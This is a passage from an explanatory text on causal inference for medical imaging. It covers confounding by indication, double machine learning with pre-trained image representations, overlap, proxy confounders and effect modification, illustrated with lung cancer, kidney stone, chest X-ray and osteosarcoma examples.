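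A chest CT probably contains only a little information about a patient's fitness. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The pectoralis major index*, measured the chest muscles of 289 patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer. Poor daily functioning was somewhat more common among patients with low muscle mass (25% against 16%), but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. After adjustment for other characteristics, patients with a larger chest muscle for their height had slightly lower odds of poor functioning. Bunk, Bennink and colleagues, in *CT-based body composition and its change through time in relation to outcomes*, found that people with less muscle on lung screening scans had a higher risk of death, so a network trained to predict survival may well use this information. The network would then adjust for fitness a little, as in the right-hand column of the table, and most of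 the bias would remain.

### Would editing the image change the label?

The direction of the arrow also matters for the label that a model learns to predict. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) proposed asking whether the label could have come out differently if someone had digitally edited the image before the label was assigned. If so, the image causes the label, and they call the task causal because the model predicts an effect from its cause. If the label would stay the same and the condition behind it produced the image, the task is anticausal because the model predicts a cause from its effect.

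Their first example is a set of skin photographs with a biopsy result for each lesion. Editing a photograph would not change what the laboratory finds in the tissue. The cancer causes the lesion's appearance, and the biopsy result stands in for the cancer, so predicting the result from the photograph is an anticausal task. If the labels were a dermatologist's verdicts of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" from looking at the lesion, the task would be causal. Their diagram also has a node for selection, because only lesions that look suspicious go to biopsy.

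Their second example is a set of brain MRI scans on which radiologists have outlined each tumour. Editing a scan would change the outline, but redrawing the outline would not change the scan, so predicting the outline from the scan is a causal task. It remains causal if the radiologists also knew the diagnosis, which only adds an arrow from disease to outline. A model trained on these scans learns to reproduce the radiologists' outlines, which may differ from the tumour's true boundary.

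The causal direction between image and label affects what can go wrong in a new hospital. In an anticausal task, where the disease affects the image, the disease can look the same everywhere but be rarer in one hospital, so the same image should give a lower probability of disease there. In a causal task, where the label is made from the image, a different mix of patients does not change how images map to labels, but it does change if the hospital's radiologists draw outlines by a different convention.

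Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify. The radiologist writes down what is visible in the image, but may also have seen blood tests or other results, and these may have mattered more than the image. In that case, a network trained on the labels has to predict conclusions from images that don't contain all the reasons for them. Castro and colleagues therefore recommend starting with how the hospital collected and labelled the data, because the images and labels alone seldom reveal the causal direction.

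Survival does not fit either type neatly. Editing the scan before the team meets could change survival, but only by changing the treatment. Otherwise, the scan and survival are associated because they share causes, such as the tumour's aggressiveness. Castro and colleagues mention this pattern and say that researchers often handle it like an anticausal task. When a model predicts survival under a named treatment, the treatment is fixed, so only the shared causes link the scan to survival.

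### Scanner, site and annotation policy

Some nodes in an imaging graph have nothing to do with the patient's biology:

- The scanner and its settings have an arrow to the image.
- The site, meaning the hospital, has an arrow to the scanner. It may also have arrows to treatment and outcome, because hospitals differ in their habits and quality of care.
- The annotation policy, meaning the rules that people follow when they label images, has an arrow to the label.

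Castro and colleagues extend the brain tumour example to a model trained on scans from a powerful research scanner, mostly of older patients, and then used in hospitals with weaker scanners. The different scanner changes how the same brain looks, and the age difference changes which brains and tumours appear in the scans.

*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) draws the graph for tissue slides from five hospitals as tumour → image ← hospital. Each hospital's staining and scanning affect how the slide looks but not whether it contains a tumour. *CIV-DG* (2026) likewise has an arrow from hospital to image artefacts and none from hospital to diagnosis. Leaving out that second arrow is reasonable for diagnosis, provided sicker patients do not go to particular hospitals. It is much less reasonable for survival, which depends on the care each hospital gives.

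In these graphs the image is a collider because disease and hospital both affect it. Tumours and heavy staining both darken a slide, so among equally dark slides, those from a hospital that stains heavily are less likely to contain a tumour. Das and Tan call the scanner a confounder, but in their graph it affects only the image. It confounds a treatment comparison only if it is linked to both treatment and outcome, for example because one hospital has both the newer scanner and the better surgeons.

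### A procedure for assigning roles

With the image in the graph, we can assign a role to each factor by working through these steps:

1. List the factors that the scan could reveal. Radiologists, oncologists and earlier studies can all suggest some. The list should go beyond the tumour, to muscle, the heart and marks left by the scanner.
2. Date each factor relative to the treatment decision. What counts is when the factor formed, which may be long before the scan. Emphysema on the 12-week scan took years to develop, while muscle loss between the two scans happened during treatment. In their 2022 study, van Amsterdam and colleagues dated the decision to the last meeting of the tumour board before treatment and recorded each variable as it stood then.
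3. Ask what causes the factor. The answer may be the treatment, or it may be two hidden variables, one of which influences the treatment and the other the outcome.
4. Ask whether the people choosing the treatment saw the factor or its cause, and whether they acted on it.
5. Ask whether the factor affects the outcome, or marks something that does, other than by influencing the choice of treatment.
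6. Read off the role.

Step 6 uses the five roles from the background section and adds a sixth, the proxy for a confounder. A factor has this role if the doctors based their decisions on its cause rather than on the factor itself. For example, if they considered a patient's fitness rather than muscle, then muscle is a proxy because it is a noisy measure of fitness.

The steps give these answers for four features of the lung cancer case:

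| Feature | When it formed | What causes it | Did the team act on it? | Does it affect survival? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | Before the decision | Mostly smoking | Yes | Yes | Confounder |
| Uneven density | Before the decision | The tumour's biology | Assumed not | Yes | Prognostic factor |
| Muscle loss between scans | After the decision | Treatment and the disease | No, it came too late | Probably | Mediator |
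| Tumour size | Before the decision | Fitness and aggressiveness | Assumed not | No, but aggressiveness does | Collider |

The two answers marked "assumed not" are the weakest, but only the one about tumour size causes a problem if it is wrong. If the radiologist's report mentioned uneven density and the team took it into account, the feature becomes a confounder. The model should use it in either case, so a wrong answer there does no harm. If the team acted on tumour size, as real teams surely do, then size is on a backdoor path, treatment ← tumour size ← aggressiveness → survival. Size is then both a confounder and a collider, and leaving it out no longer removes the bias.

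Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, doubts that anyone can answer the fourth question reliably for images. A patient may have had an X-ray, a CT and an MRI, and clinical knowledge seldom shows which of them influenced the treatment decision. Jung's method divides the pre-treatment images into blocks and holds some out. It then looks for a summary of the remaining blocks that predicts who was treated as well without the held-out blocks as with them, and adjusts for that summary. It repeats this for different divisions and takes the most common result. The method doesn't require knowing which images the doctors used, but it assumes that the most common result is correct, which the data cannot confirm.

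### Feeding in the whole image

A network that receives the whole first scan conditions on emphysema, uneven density and tumour size together, and the 12-week scan would add muscle loss. In a regression, one could easily remove tumour size by deleting its column, but the numbers in a network's representation are not labelled by factor.

Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) explain in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* that a network's later layers can undo any reversible linear mixing of the representation, so training need not favour one mixture over another. Suppose one network represents a scan by two numbers, s for tumour size and e for emphysema, and predicts risk as 2s + e. Another might represent the scan by s + e and s − e, and make the same prediction as 1.5(s + e) + 0.5(s − e). Deleting either number from the second network would remove part of the information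 on both size and emphysema.

Schulte and colleagues also require that, when the image is an adjustment set, adjusting for its representation gives the same average outcome under each treatment as adjusting for the full image. The condition is useful because a short list of numbers makes it possible to find similar patients who received different treatments, which is practically impossible with whole scans. But it assumes that the full image is safe to adjust for. In the lung cancer case it is not, because the image includes tumour size, and a representation that preserved everything in the image would also preserve the bias.

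One solution is to separate the factors. Radiologists or software can measure emphysema and uneven density for use in an ordinary regression, but the model then misses any useful feature that nobody thought to measure. Alternatively, researchers can train the network to leave tumour size out of its representation. It is still uncertain whether networks can separate causes in this way. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 82 studies that use causal ideas to make imaging models work across hospitals. They concluded that it remains largely unverified whether the learned representations capture causes or only correlations that happen to be stable.

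The other option is to change the question or the data. A forecast under usual care can use the whole scan as long as doctors' habits stay the same, and a model trained on a randomised trial can use everything on a scan taken before randomisation.

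## Confounders: features that influenced the choice of treatment

Many of the reasons doctors choose a treatment also affect how the patient fares. Epidemiologists call the resulting bias confounding by indication, the indication being the reason for giving a treatment. Many of these reasons can be seen on scans. Schulte and colleagues mention fractures, where the extent of the break on an X-ray influences both whether the patient has surgery and how they recover. If the worst breaks go to surgery, simply comparing patients who had surgery with those who didn't makes surgery look worse than it is.

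### The kidney stone counts

The standard example is the kidney stone study that Glymour describes. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) looked for the most successful and cost-effective treatment. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. The keyhole operation succeeded more often than open surgery and cost about half as much (£1,861 against £3,500), so on the overall figures there was little reason to choose open surgery.

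*Confounding*, a web article about the study, gives the counts by stone size:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 357 |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 343 |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 700 |

Doctors see the size of a stone on imaging before they operate, and they tried to avoid open surgery except for very large stones. As a result, the success rate of open surgery is 4.6 percentage points lower in the raw data but 5.4 points higher (83.3% against 77.9%) after the adjustment formula accounts for stone size.

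*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) points out that if a hospital trusted the raw figures and gave everyone the keyhole operation, its results would be worse than expected. By the formula, its success rate would be 77.9%, not the 82.6% in its records.

A model that helps to choose between the operations must therefore use stone size. Without it, the network would again compare the operations as the bottom row of the table does. But adjusting for size removes only the bias that comes from size. *Confounding* raises the possibility that an experienced surgeon was available for only some operations, which could have affected both the choice of operation and the result. Nobody can tell from these counts whether this happened.

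### Outcome models, propensity scores and double machine learning

Stone size had two values, so a table with four cells was enough. A scan has far too many possible values for a table, so we need models to estimate the entries. There are two natural things to model.

An outcome model, g(t, w), estimates the average outcome of patients with factors w who received treatment t. To estimate the average treatment effect, one predicts each patient's outcome under both treatments and averages the differences. The adjustment formula did this with the success rates for each stone size.

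A propensity score, m(w), is the probability that a patient with factors w receives the treatment. For open surgery, it was 87/357 (24%) for patients with small stones and 263/343 (77%) for those with large stones. Weighting each treated patient by 1/m(w) makes the 87 open operations for small stones represent all 357 patients with small stones. The weighted success rate is (81 × 357/87 + 192 × 343/263) / 700 = 83.3%, the same as before.

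With flexible models neither route is reliable alone, because a model trained on a limited number of patients is always somewhat wrong and the error goes straight into the estimated effect. Double machine learning uses both models. For each patient i, let tᵢ be 1 if the patient received the treatment and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be the outcome. The estimate is the average over all patients of

g(1, wᵢ) − g(0, wᵢ) + tᵢ (yᵢ − g(1, wᵢ)) / m(wᵢ) − (1 − tᵢ)(yᵢ − g(0, wᵢ)) / (1 − m(wᵢ))

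The first two terms are the outcome model's estimate of the effect. The other two correct this estimate using the model's errors on the treated and untreated patients, weighted with the propensity score so that they represent all patients.

Suppose an outcome model fitted to the kidney stone data leaves out stone size, so that it predicts 78.0% success for every open operation and 82.6% for every keyhole operation. It estimates the effect of open surgery as −4.6 points. Its predictions for open surgery are too low for small stones and too high for large ones. With the right propensity scores, the correction adds 5.3 points to the estimate from the open operations and 4.7 from the keyhole operations, which gives the correct 5.4. The estimate is also correct if the outcome model includes size but the propensity score is wrongly set at 50% for everyone, because the outcome model's errors average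 zero in each cell of the table and so add nothing under any weighting.

Usually both models are somewhat wrong, and the bias is roughly the product of their errors. If the outcome model is off by 5 points and the propensity score by 10%, the estimate is off by about half a point. The method can therefore work even with models whose errors shrink slowly as the sample grows.

The remaining step is to split the patients into parts and, for each part, train both models on the other parts. Otherwise, a large network could memorise the outcomes of its training patients, which would bring both its errors on them and the correction close to zero.

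### Confounders that nobody has measured

The kidney stone data include the size of each stone. Oncologists may also react to a tumour's ragged edge or its closeness to a blood vessel, and often nobody records this. If the image shows what they reacted to, it can replace w as an input, and the models can learn to detect those features.

Schulte and colleagues studied how to do this when there are too few patients to train a network from scratch, as is usual in medicine. They take a network already trained on other images, run each scan through it, and use its representation z in both models. For this to work, the representation must be a valid adjustment set. They distinguish this from two stricter conditions, which require the representation to predict each patient's average outcome, or the full range of outcomes, as well as the image does. A valid representation can be worse at prediction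 than the image. For example, suppose it kept the stone's size but lost its hardness. If hardness affected success but not the choice of operation, the estimated average outcome under each operation would still be correct.

Validity is hard to check because a direct test would compare the result with an adjustment for the whole image, which the representation is supposed to make unnecessary. The network's original training was also unrelated to the treatment decision, so the network may not have kept the features that doctors acted on.

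Even with a valid representation, the choice of model matters. Statisticians with many inputs and few patients often use the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The lasso works well if only a few inputs matter, and each split in a tree uses one input. A network's representation suits neither method, because its numbers are an arbitrary mixture of the underlying features. Suppose doctors choose chemotherapy based on emphysema (e) alone, and the representation consists of s + e and s − e, where s is tumour size. The treatment decision then depends on both numbers, since e is half their difference, and a tree would have to approximate a slanted boundary in steps. Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every mixture destroys both sparsity (only a few inputs matter) and additivity (the inputs' effects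 simply add up). With 1,024 numbers, nearly all of which matter a little, the lasso has no small set of inputs to select.

An ordinary linear regression does not have this problem, because mixing its inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Neural networks can also undo the mixture, but a smooth target function alone does not guarantee that they learn fast enough. For a function of d inputs with s bounded derivatives, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of patients. With 1,024 inputs and s = 2, halving the error would take 2^514 times as many patients.

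Representations of real scans fill only a small part of the available space, which makes the problem easier. For the chest X-rays that Schulte and colleagues used, about 12 numbers would describe the variation in representations of 1,024 numbers. Halving the error would still take 256 times as many patients. That is too slow for double machine learning, which requires the errors of both its models to shrink at about n^(−1/4), or to halve with 16 times as many patients. So they also assume that the functions being learned combine only a few quantities at each step. Under these assumptions, they prove that neural networks learn fast enough for the estimate to have valid confidence intervals, provided each step takes in fewer quantities than twice its number of derivatives.

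### The chest X-ray experiments

To test this, Schulte and colleagues needed data where the true effect was known. They started with 5,863 chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou, each labeled as showing pneumonia or not, and kept one per child, which left 3,769. Then they simulated a treatment and an outcome. Children with pneumonia had a 70% chance of receiving the treatment, and the others had a 30% chance. The treatment raised the outcome by 2, pneumonia lowered it, and they added random noise. Pneumonia was the only confounder. They gave the estimators the X-rays but not the labels.

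The estimators worked from the 1,024 numbers that a network trained on other chest X-ray collections produced for each image. The experiments used a close relative of the formula above: one predicts the outcome and the treatment from the representation, and then regresses the unexplained part of the outcome on the unexplained part of the treatment. The results were as follows:

- The raw comparison was far too low, as expected.
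- Double machine learning with linear models came much closer, and its confidence intervals were wide enough to include the true effect as often as they should.
- With the lasso or a random forest in place of the linear models, double machine learning was biased downwards and its intervals were too narrow.
- An outcome model alone was also biased with too narrow intervals, whichever type of model it used.

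In a harder version, a second network compressed the representation into five numbers, which served as the confounder in place of a label. Random forests failed again. Neural networks had much less bias, but only double machine learning gave trustworthy confidence intervals.

Schulte and colleagues also compared the pre-trained network with small networks trained from scratch on the same task, using 500 of the X-rays. Double machine learning gave unbiased estimates with the pre-trained representation and clearly biased ones with the five-layer networks trained from scratch. The result was the same with a two-layer network, and with all 3,769 images. A few thousand scans are a large collection by medical standards, so this is a strong practical argument for pre-training.

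They also built a case in which every method should fail. Treatment and outcome depended on the product of all 1,024 numbers, rather than on a function that combines a few quantities at a time. Every estimator was substantially biased, including double machine learning with neural networks.

These experiments show that the method can recover an effect if the image contains the confounder, but they cannot show that it does so for real patients, because the simulated treatment decisions depended only on pneumonia and chance. In a hospital, doctors would also have examined the child before deciding.

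### When the image contains only part of the confounder

A later experiment with the same X-ray collection is less encouraging. Jung wanted to use the pneumonia label as a hidden confounder but decided against it because a linear model of image features explained only 66% of the label's variance. Jung concluded that no adjustment using the image could recover the true effect, because the image would not capture all of the confounder.

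About 73% of the children in the collection had pneumonia. With the treatment probabilities that Schulte and colleagues used, and an outcome that pneumonia lowers by 1, the unadjusted comparison is off by 0.33. If the image accounts for 66% of the variance in pneumonia, adjusting for the image leaves an error of 0.12, a little over a third of the original bias. More patients would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

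Schulte and colleagues found hardly any bias over 200 repetitions with linear models, so their representation must have captured more of the label than Jung's did. This is probably because they used larger images (224 pixels across instead of 64) and a network already trained on many chest X-rays. The 66% therefore applies only to one set of features and a linear model, and the X-ray itself may contain more information. But as Jung argues, whatever the representation misses still biases the estimate.

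For the experiment, Jung replaced the label with a severity score that another network had computed from the X-ray, so the image fully determined the confounder. The features now explained 91% of the score's variance. The true effect was 1, and the raw difference between treated and untreated patients was about 2.1. Adjusting for the image reduced the estimate to 1.13, and adjusting for the severity score itself gave 1.00. Adjusting for the image therefore left about 12% of the bias, similar to the 9% of the score's variance that the features did not explain.

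In a hospital there is no severity score to compare with. A researcher who adjusts for a representation sees only that the estimate moves, and it would move in the same direction whether the representation captured two thirds of the confounder or all of it.

### Overlap

Researchers who work on propensity scores usually call the positivity assumption "overlap". It requires m(w) to be above some small number ε and below 1 − ε for every patient.

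The kidney stone data have good overlap, because doctors treated 80 large stones with the keyhole operation and 87 small ones with open surgery. Suppose instead that doctors had treated every large stone with open surgery. We would then have no data on the keyhole operation's success rate for large stones, which the adjustment formula requires. That rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The success rate if everyone had the keyhole operation would lie between 0.867 × 0.51 = 44% and 44% + 49% = 93%, so we could not tell whether the keyhole operation was better or worse than open surgery, at 83%.

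Images make this problem worse. Analysts adjust for a scan because doctors acted on it, but if doctors acted on nothing else and always read it the same way, all patients with the same scan received the same treatment. The more closely treatment follows the scan, the fewer comparisons remain. Estimating the effect of treatment therefore requires variation in treatment that is unrelated to the patient's prospects, for instance because two doctors read the same scan differently or because the operating theatre was full. The Chinese hospital in the lung cancer example had no fixed rule for adding chemotherapy, so some overlap is plausible.

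Overlap can also exist but be too weak to be useful. A treated patient whose propensity score was 1% counts as 100 patients, so a chance event affecting that patient can swing the result. Jung proves an upper limit on the bias that remains when treated and untreated patients are not quite comparable. The limit contains the factor 1/(η(1 − η)), where η is the smallest probability that any patient had of getting either treatment. The factor is 4 if every patient had an even chance, 11 if η is 10%, and 101 if η is 1%, so the limit allows about 25 times as much bias from the same small imbalance in the last case as in the first.

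Analysts often respond by clipping, which means replacing any propensity score below, say, 5% with 5%. This stops single patients from dominating the estimate, but for kinds of patients who never received one of the treatments, the estimate then depends on the outcome model's extrapolation from other patients. Leaving such patients out and saying so is more honest. In the English comparison of surgery with radiotherapy for early lung cancer, for example, a patient whose tumour position rules out radiotherapy has no counterpart in the radiotherapy group, so the records can support an estimate only for patients who could have had either treatment.

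### Confounders outside the image

A network cannot adjust for what the scan doesn't show, and a scan shows little of a lung cancer patient's general fitness. There may be proxies for fitness, such as a score of daily functioning, but adjusting for a proxy as if it were the confounder leaves bias. In the invented example where doctors judged emphysema by a perfect breathing test, a useless chemotherapy still appeared to help by 8.8 points among patients with the same scan result.

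An analyst who knows how often the proxy is wrong can correct for the error, even without a record of who had emphysema. In that example, the sign of emphysema appeared on the scans of 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others. Of 1,000 patients who received chemotherapy, 320 have the sign and 560 survive, and 160 of the survivors have the sign. If x of the 1,000 have emphysema, then 0.8x + 0.2(1,000 − x) = 320, so x = 200. The same equation for the survivors, 0.8x + 0.2(560 − x) = 160, gives 80 survivors with emphysema. Survival is therefore 80/200 = 40% with emphysema and 480/800 = 60% without it. The same steps also give 40% and 60% for 1,000 patients who did not get chemotherapy, so the apparent benefit disappears.

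The method needs accurate error rates. If an analyst assumed that the sign appeared in 90% of cases when it actually appeared in 80%, the equations would give a benefit of 3.8 points for a treatment that does nothing. The method also requires that the sign depend only on emphysema, with no other link to the treatment or survival.

In practice no one knows the error rates of a measure of fitness, because no one can observe fitness. The 2022 study by van Amsterdam and colleagues of chemotherapy and radiotherapy for stage III lung cancer instead relied on assumptions about the shape of each relationship. In their graph, fitness has arrows to treatment, to survival, and to two recorded proxies, the daily functioning score and kidney function. The tumour's behaviour, also hidden, affects survival and, among other things, weight loss. A proxy must not itself influence treatment or survival. That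 assumption is reasonable for a score that only records a doctor's impression, but more doubtful for kidney function, since poor kidney function can rule out some chemotherapy drugs.

They then wrote an equation for every variable in the graph and built in background knowledge, such as the rule that a fitter patient could not have a worse expected functioning score. They discarded versions of the model that did not reproduce the correlations that a shared hidden cause should produce among the proxies, the treatment and survival. The fitted model gives a range of likely fitness values for each patient, and the adjustment formula can average over that range.

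The patients came from nine hospitals in the Utrecht region. Those who had both treatments at once were younger (61 on average, against 68) and more often had the best functioning score (62% against 43%). The hazard ratios, where a value below 1 favours simultaneous treatment, have these intervals:

| Method | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 0.66 | 0.53–0.82 |
| Adjusted for the recorded factors | 0.81 | 0.60–1.09 |
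| Hidden fitness, estimated from proxies | 1.01 | 0.68–1.53 |
| Randomised trials | 0.84 | 0.74–0.95 |

The ordinary adjustment gives a result closer to the trials' than the proxy method does. Van Amsterdam and colleagues attribute the proxy method's difference from the trials to the trials' patients being fitter. Only 1% of them had a poor functioning score, against 10% in Utrecht. If less fit patients gain less from simultaneous treatment, the true ratio for the Utrecht patients should be above 0.84.

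They tested this by keeping only patients who resembled those in the trials, which they defined as patients the model rated likely to get simultaneous treatment. As they raised the required probability from zero to 25%, 50% and 75%, the ratio fell from 1.01 to 1.00, 0.98 and 0.95. This is the expected direction, but the last figure is based on 55 patients and is still far from the trial result. In another check, patients with low estimated fitness were more likely to break off simultaneous treatment, as expected, though the AUC was only 0.61. The explanation is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

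Jung's method, which holds out blocks of the images, also uses the images as proxies. After adjustment, it checks whether treated and untreated patients look alike in the held-out block. In simulations with a true effect of 1, holding out one badly chosen block gave an estimate of about 0.65, yet the result passed the check in 79 of 80 data sets. The final estimate was right only because the estimates from the good blocks outweighed the one from the bad block.

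### An application to bone cancer

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to patients with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, in *Radiomics-based causal machine learning for exploratory treatment-effect estimation of neoadjuvant chemotherapy*. They asked whether patients live longer if they have four or more cycles of chemotherapy before surgery than if they have fewer. Guidelines do not fix the number of cycles, and doctors decide partly from imaging. The study had 34 patients from one hospital in Shanghai, 16 with four or more cycles and 18 with fewer.

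A reader outlined each tumour on an MRI scan from before treatment, and software calculated radiomic features, which are measurements of brightness, shape and texture by fixed formulas. A lasso kept 14 of them. Unlike the numbers in a network's representation, radiomic features have fixed definitions, so it is not unreasonable to hope that only a few matter. Together with clinical factors, these went into three kinds of model that predicted the chance of surviving two years under each option:

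| Approach | Estimated effect of more cycles on two-year survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome model with treatment as an input | −8.1 points | −16.4 to 0.4 |
| A separate outcome model for each group | +2.0 points | 0.8 to 3.0 |
| Separate models, combined with propensity scores | −10.7 points | −19.1 to 1.1 |

The three approaches adjust for the same factors in the same patients but give conflicting results on whether more chemotherapy helps. Yuan and colleagues say the results are unstable and should not guide treatment.

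The interval in the second row is also misleadingly narrow, so the fact that it excludes zero is weak evidence of a benefit. The survival of 7 patients was unknown, which left 12 in one group and 15 in the other. One more death among the 12 would lower that group's survival by 8 points, so an interval only about 2 points wide cannot reflect the real uncertainty. The models in this row also had an AUC of 0.5 on the training data, no better than chance.

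The treatment groups also overlapped poorly in sex. Only one of the 16 patients with more cycles was female, compared with 9 of the 18 with fewer, so any estimate for women under the longer treatment depends on a single patient. Much of what influences the number of cycles is missing from the first scan. Doctors may continue chemotherapy because the tumour has responded badly, which would make the longer treatment look harmful, or because the patient is tolerating it well, which would make it look helpful. Yuan and colleagues had no full record of response or tolerance, and even a perfect reading of the scan could not have supplied them because both happen after it.

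## Features that affect only the outcome or only the treatment

A confounder such as emphysema affects both the choice of treatment and survival, but many features visible on a scan affect only one of the two. In the lung cancer graph, uneven density within the tumour affects survival, but the team does not consider it when choosing treatment. An old shoulder injury at the edge of the same scan might influence the choice of treatment without affecting how long the patient lives. A model should include the uneven density but should usually leave out the shoulder injury.

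### Why prognostic factors help

Uneven density lies on no backdoor path, so conditioning on it cannot block or open one. Conditioning on it is therefore safe, and it also makes the estimated treatment effect more precise.

Suppose that half the patients in a trial have tumours of uneven density, that 20% of these patients survive two years compared with 80% of the others, and that the treatment does nothing. Researchers randomise 200 patients to each arm. Overall survival is 50%, so the standard error of the difference between the arms (its typical chance error) is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 5 percentage points. Within each density group, the variance of the outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 instead of 0.25, so comparing patients in the same group lowers the standard error to 4 points. Without the density measurement, the researchers would need 56% more patients for the same precision.

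The gain arises because one arm will usually have a few more uneven tumours than the other by chance, which makes that arm look worse, and adjusting for density corrects this. Predictions improve by the same amount, since the average squared error falls from 0.25 for a model that predicts 50% for everyone to 0.16 for a model that uses density.

### Odds ratios that change without confounding

Adding a prognostic factor can change an odds ratio or a hazard ratio even if there is no confounding at all. The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of dying, and an odds ratio divides the odds with treatment by the odds without it. In this invented trial, half of each arm has uneven tumours:

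| | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven density | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| Even density | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| All patients | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 3.4 |

The treatment multiplies the odds of survival by 4 in both groups, but by only 3.4 in all patients together. The results differ because the odds are a curved function of the probability, not because of bias. Averaging the groups' probabilities and then calculating the odds ratio gives a different result from calculating it in each group. The difference in survival doesn't have this problem, and is 30 percentage points in each group and in all patients together.

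A hazard ratio can change over time because the mix of surviving patients changes differently in each arm. Suppose the yearly death rate without treatment is 1.0 for patients with uneven tumours and 0.2 for those with even ones, and treatment halves both. At the start, the hazard ratio across all patients is 0.5. After two years, most untreated patients with uneven tumours have died, so the untreated survivors are mainly low-risk, while more high-risk patients are still alive in the treated arm. The hazard ratio is then 0.67, although treatment still halves every patient's death rate.

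Some analysts call a factor a confounder if adding it changes the estimate by more than 10%. By this rule, density in the table would be a confounder, because adding it raises the odds ratio by 16%, but density has no influence on treatment. The direction of the change is more informative than its size. Adding a purely prognostic factor moves an odds or hazard ratio away from 1. In the Utrecht study of chemotherapy and radiotherapy, adjustment moved the hazard ratio from 0.66 to 0.81, closer to 1, so confounding must explain that change.

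On this scale, including density also makes the estimate less precise. With 400 patients in the trial above, the standard error of the log odds ratio rises from 0.21 to 0.23. But the estimate grows proportionally more, from 1.24 to 1.39, so the trial is still slightly better at detecting the effect.

### High risk does not mean high benefit

Risk and benefit do not always go together, as in the American programme for unemployed people. *Prostate Cancer Risk Factors Do Not Predict Hormone Therapy Benefit* (Oncology Nursing News, 2026) describes a test of this link in prostate cancer. Kishan and colleagues pooled the records of 4,781 men from five randomised trials of radiotherapy after prostate surgery, with or without hormone therapy, which lowers the hormones that feed the cancer. They counted how many of four warning signs each man had in the removed tissue, such as a high grade or cancer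 cells at the cut edge. The death rate was 25% higher for each additional sign, so the count is clearly prognostic.

To test whether it also predicts who benefits, they estimated an interaction hazard ratio, the factor by which the hazard ratio for hormone therapy changes with each additional sign. A value of 1 means that the relative benefit does not depend on the number of signs. The estimate was 0.93 for death (95% interval 0.79–1.10) and 0.88 for metastasis or death (0.77–1.01). Neither differs significantly from 1, but the interval for metastasis or death barely includes 1, so an interaction remains possible. If 0.88 were the true value, the hazard ratio for a man with all four signs would be 0.88⁴ = 0.60 times that of a man with none, an important difference.

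A treatment with the same relative benefit for everyone still gives different absolute benefits to patients with different baseline risks, as with the drug that cuts every risk by a quarter. The same happens when a treatment cuts everyone's odds by the same proportion. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a treatment that lowers the log odds by 1 for everybody. It cuts a risk of 50% to 27%, a gain of 23 points, and a risk of 27% to 12%, a gain of 15 points. By the same formula, a risk of 5% falls to about 2%. Baseline risk is therefore an effect modifier when the effect is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as an odds ratio.

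### Why the graph does not show effect modification

In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam and colleagues draw a graph for a hypothetical study of whether the benefit of surgery over radiotherapy for early-stage lung cancer depends on a genetic variant. The study's researchers run the genetic test only for the study, so the result cannot have influenced treatment. The graph has arrows from age to treatment and survival, because older patients are less likely to get surgery and age also affects survival. It also has arrows from the variant to survival and from treatment to survival. Age is the only confounder, so adjusting for it is enough to remove the confounding.

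The graph would look the same whether or not the variant changed the benefit of surgery. Its arrows mean that survival is some function of age, variant and treatment, but they leave the function open. Suppose that, among patients of a certain age, the percentage who survive is

60 + 10S − 20V + dSV

where S is 1 for surgery and 0 for radiotherapy, and V is 1 for patients with the variant. The last term is the interaction, and d is its size.

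| | Radiotherapy | Surgery | Gain from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variant | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Variant, if d = 0 | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Variant, if d = −20 | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

If d is 0, the variant is only prognostic, and everyone should have surgery. If d is −20, patients with the variant should have radiotherapy. To estimate d, the researchers calculate the gain from surgery over radiotherapy among carriers of the same age, do the same among non-carriers, and subtract the second gain from the first. A linear model that includes the variant without an interaction term forces d to be 0, so it would miss the difference no matter how many patients were in the data.

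Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data. In the trial of 400 patients, the overall effect had a standard error of 5 points. If half the patients carry the variant, the effect in each half has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 10 points. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the overall effect would therefore take four times as many patients.

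### Predicting individual effects from trial data

A model trained on a randomised trial can use every feature of the first scan, because treatment is assigned by chance and no feature has an arrow into it. Hoogland and colleagues stress that this applies only to what was known at randomisation, which excludes the 12-week scan. The model also estimates the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not patients complete it.

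To predict individual effects, Hoogland and colleagues fit a model of the outcome to both arms together, such as this logistic regression:

logit P(Y = 1 | t, x) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂x + β₃xt

Logit means the logarithm of the odds, t is the treatment, and x stands for the patient's features, each with its own coefficients. The β₂ term contains the features' prognostic value, and the β₃ term contains the interactions. The predicted treatment effect is the difference between the patient's risk with t = 1 and with t = 0. If β₃ is zero, this difference still varies between patients because their baseline risks differ. If every feature has an interaction, the model is equivalent to a separate regression in each arm. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, and the predicted effect is an average over patients who share the same features, so it is "individual" only in a loose sense.

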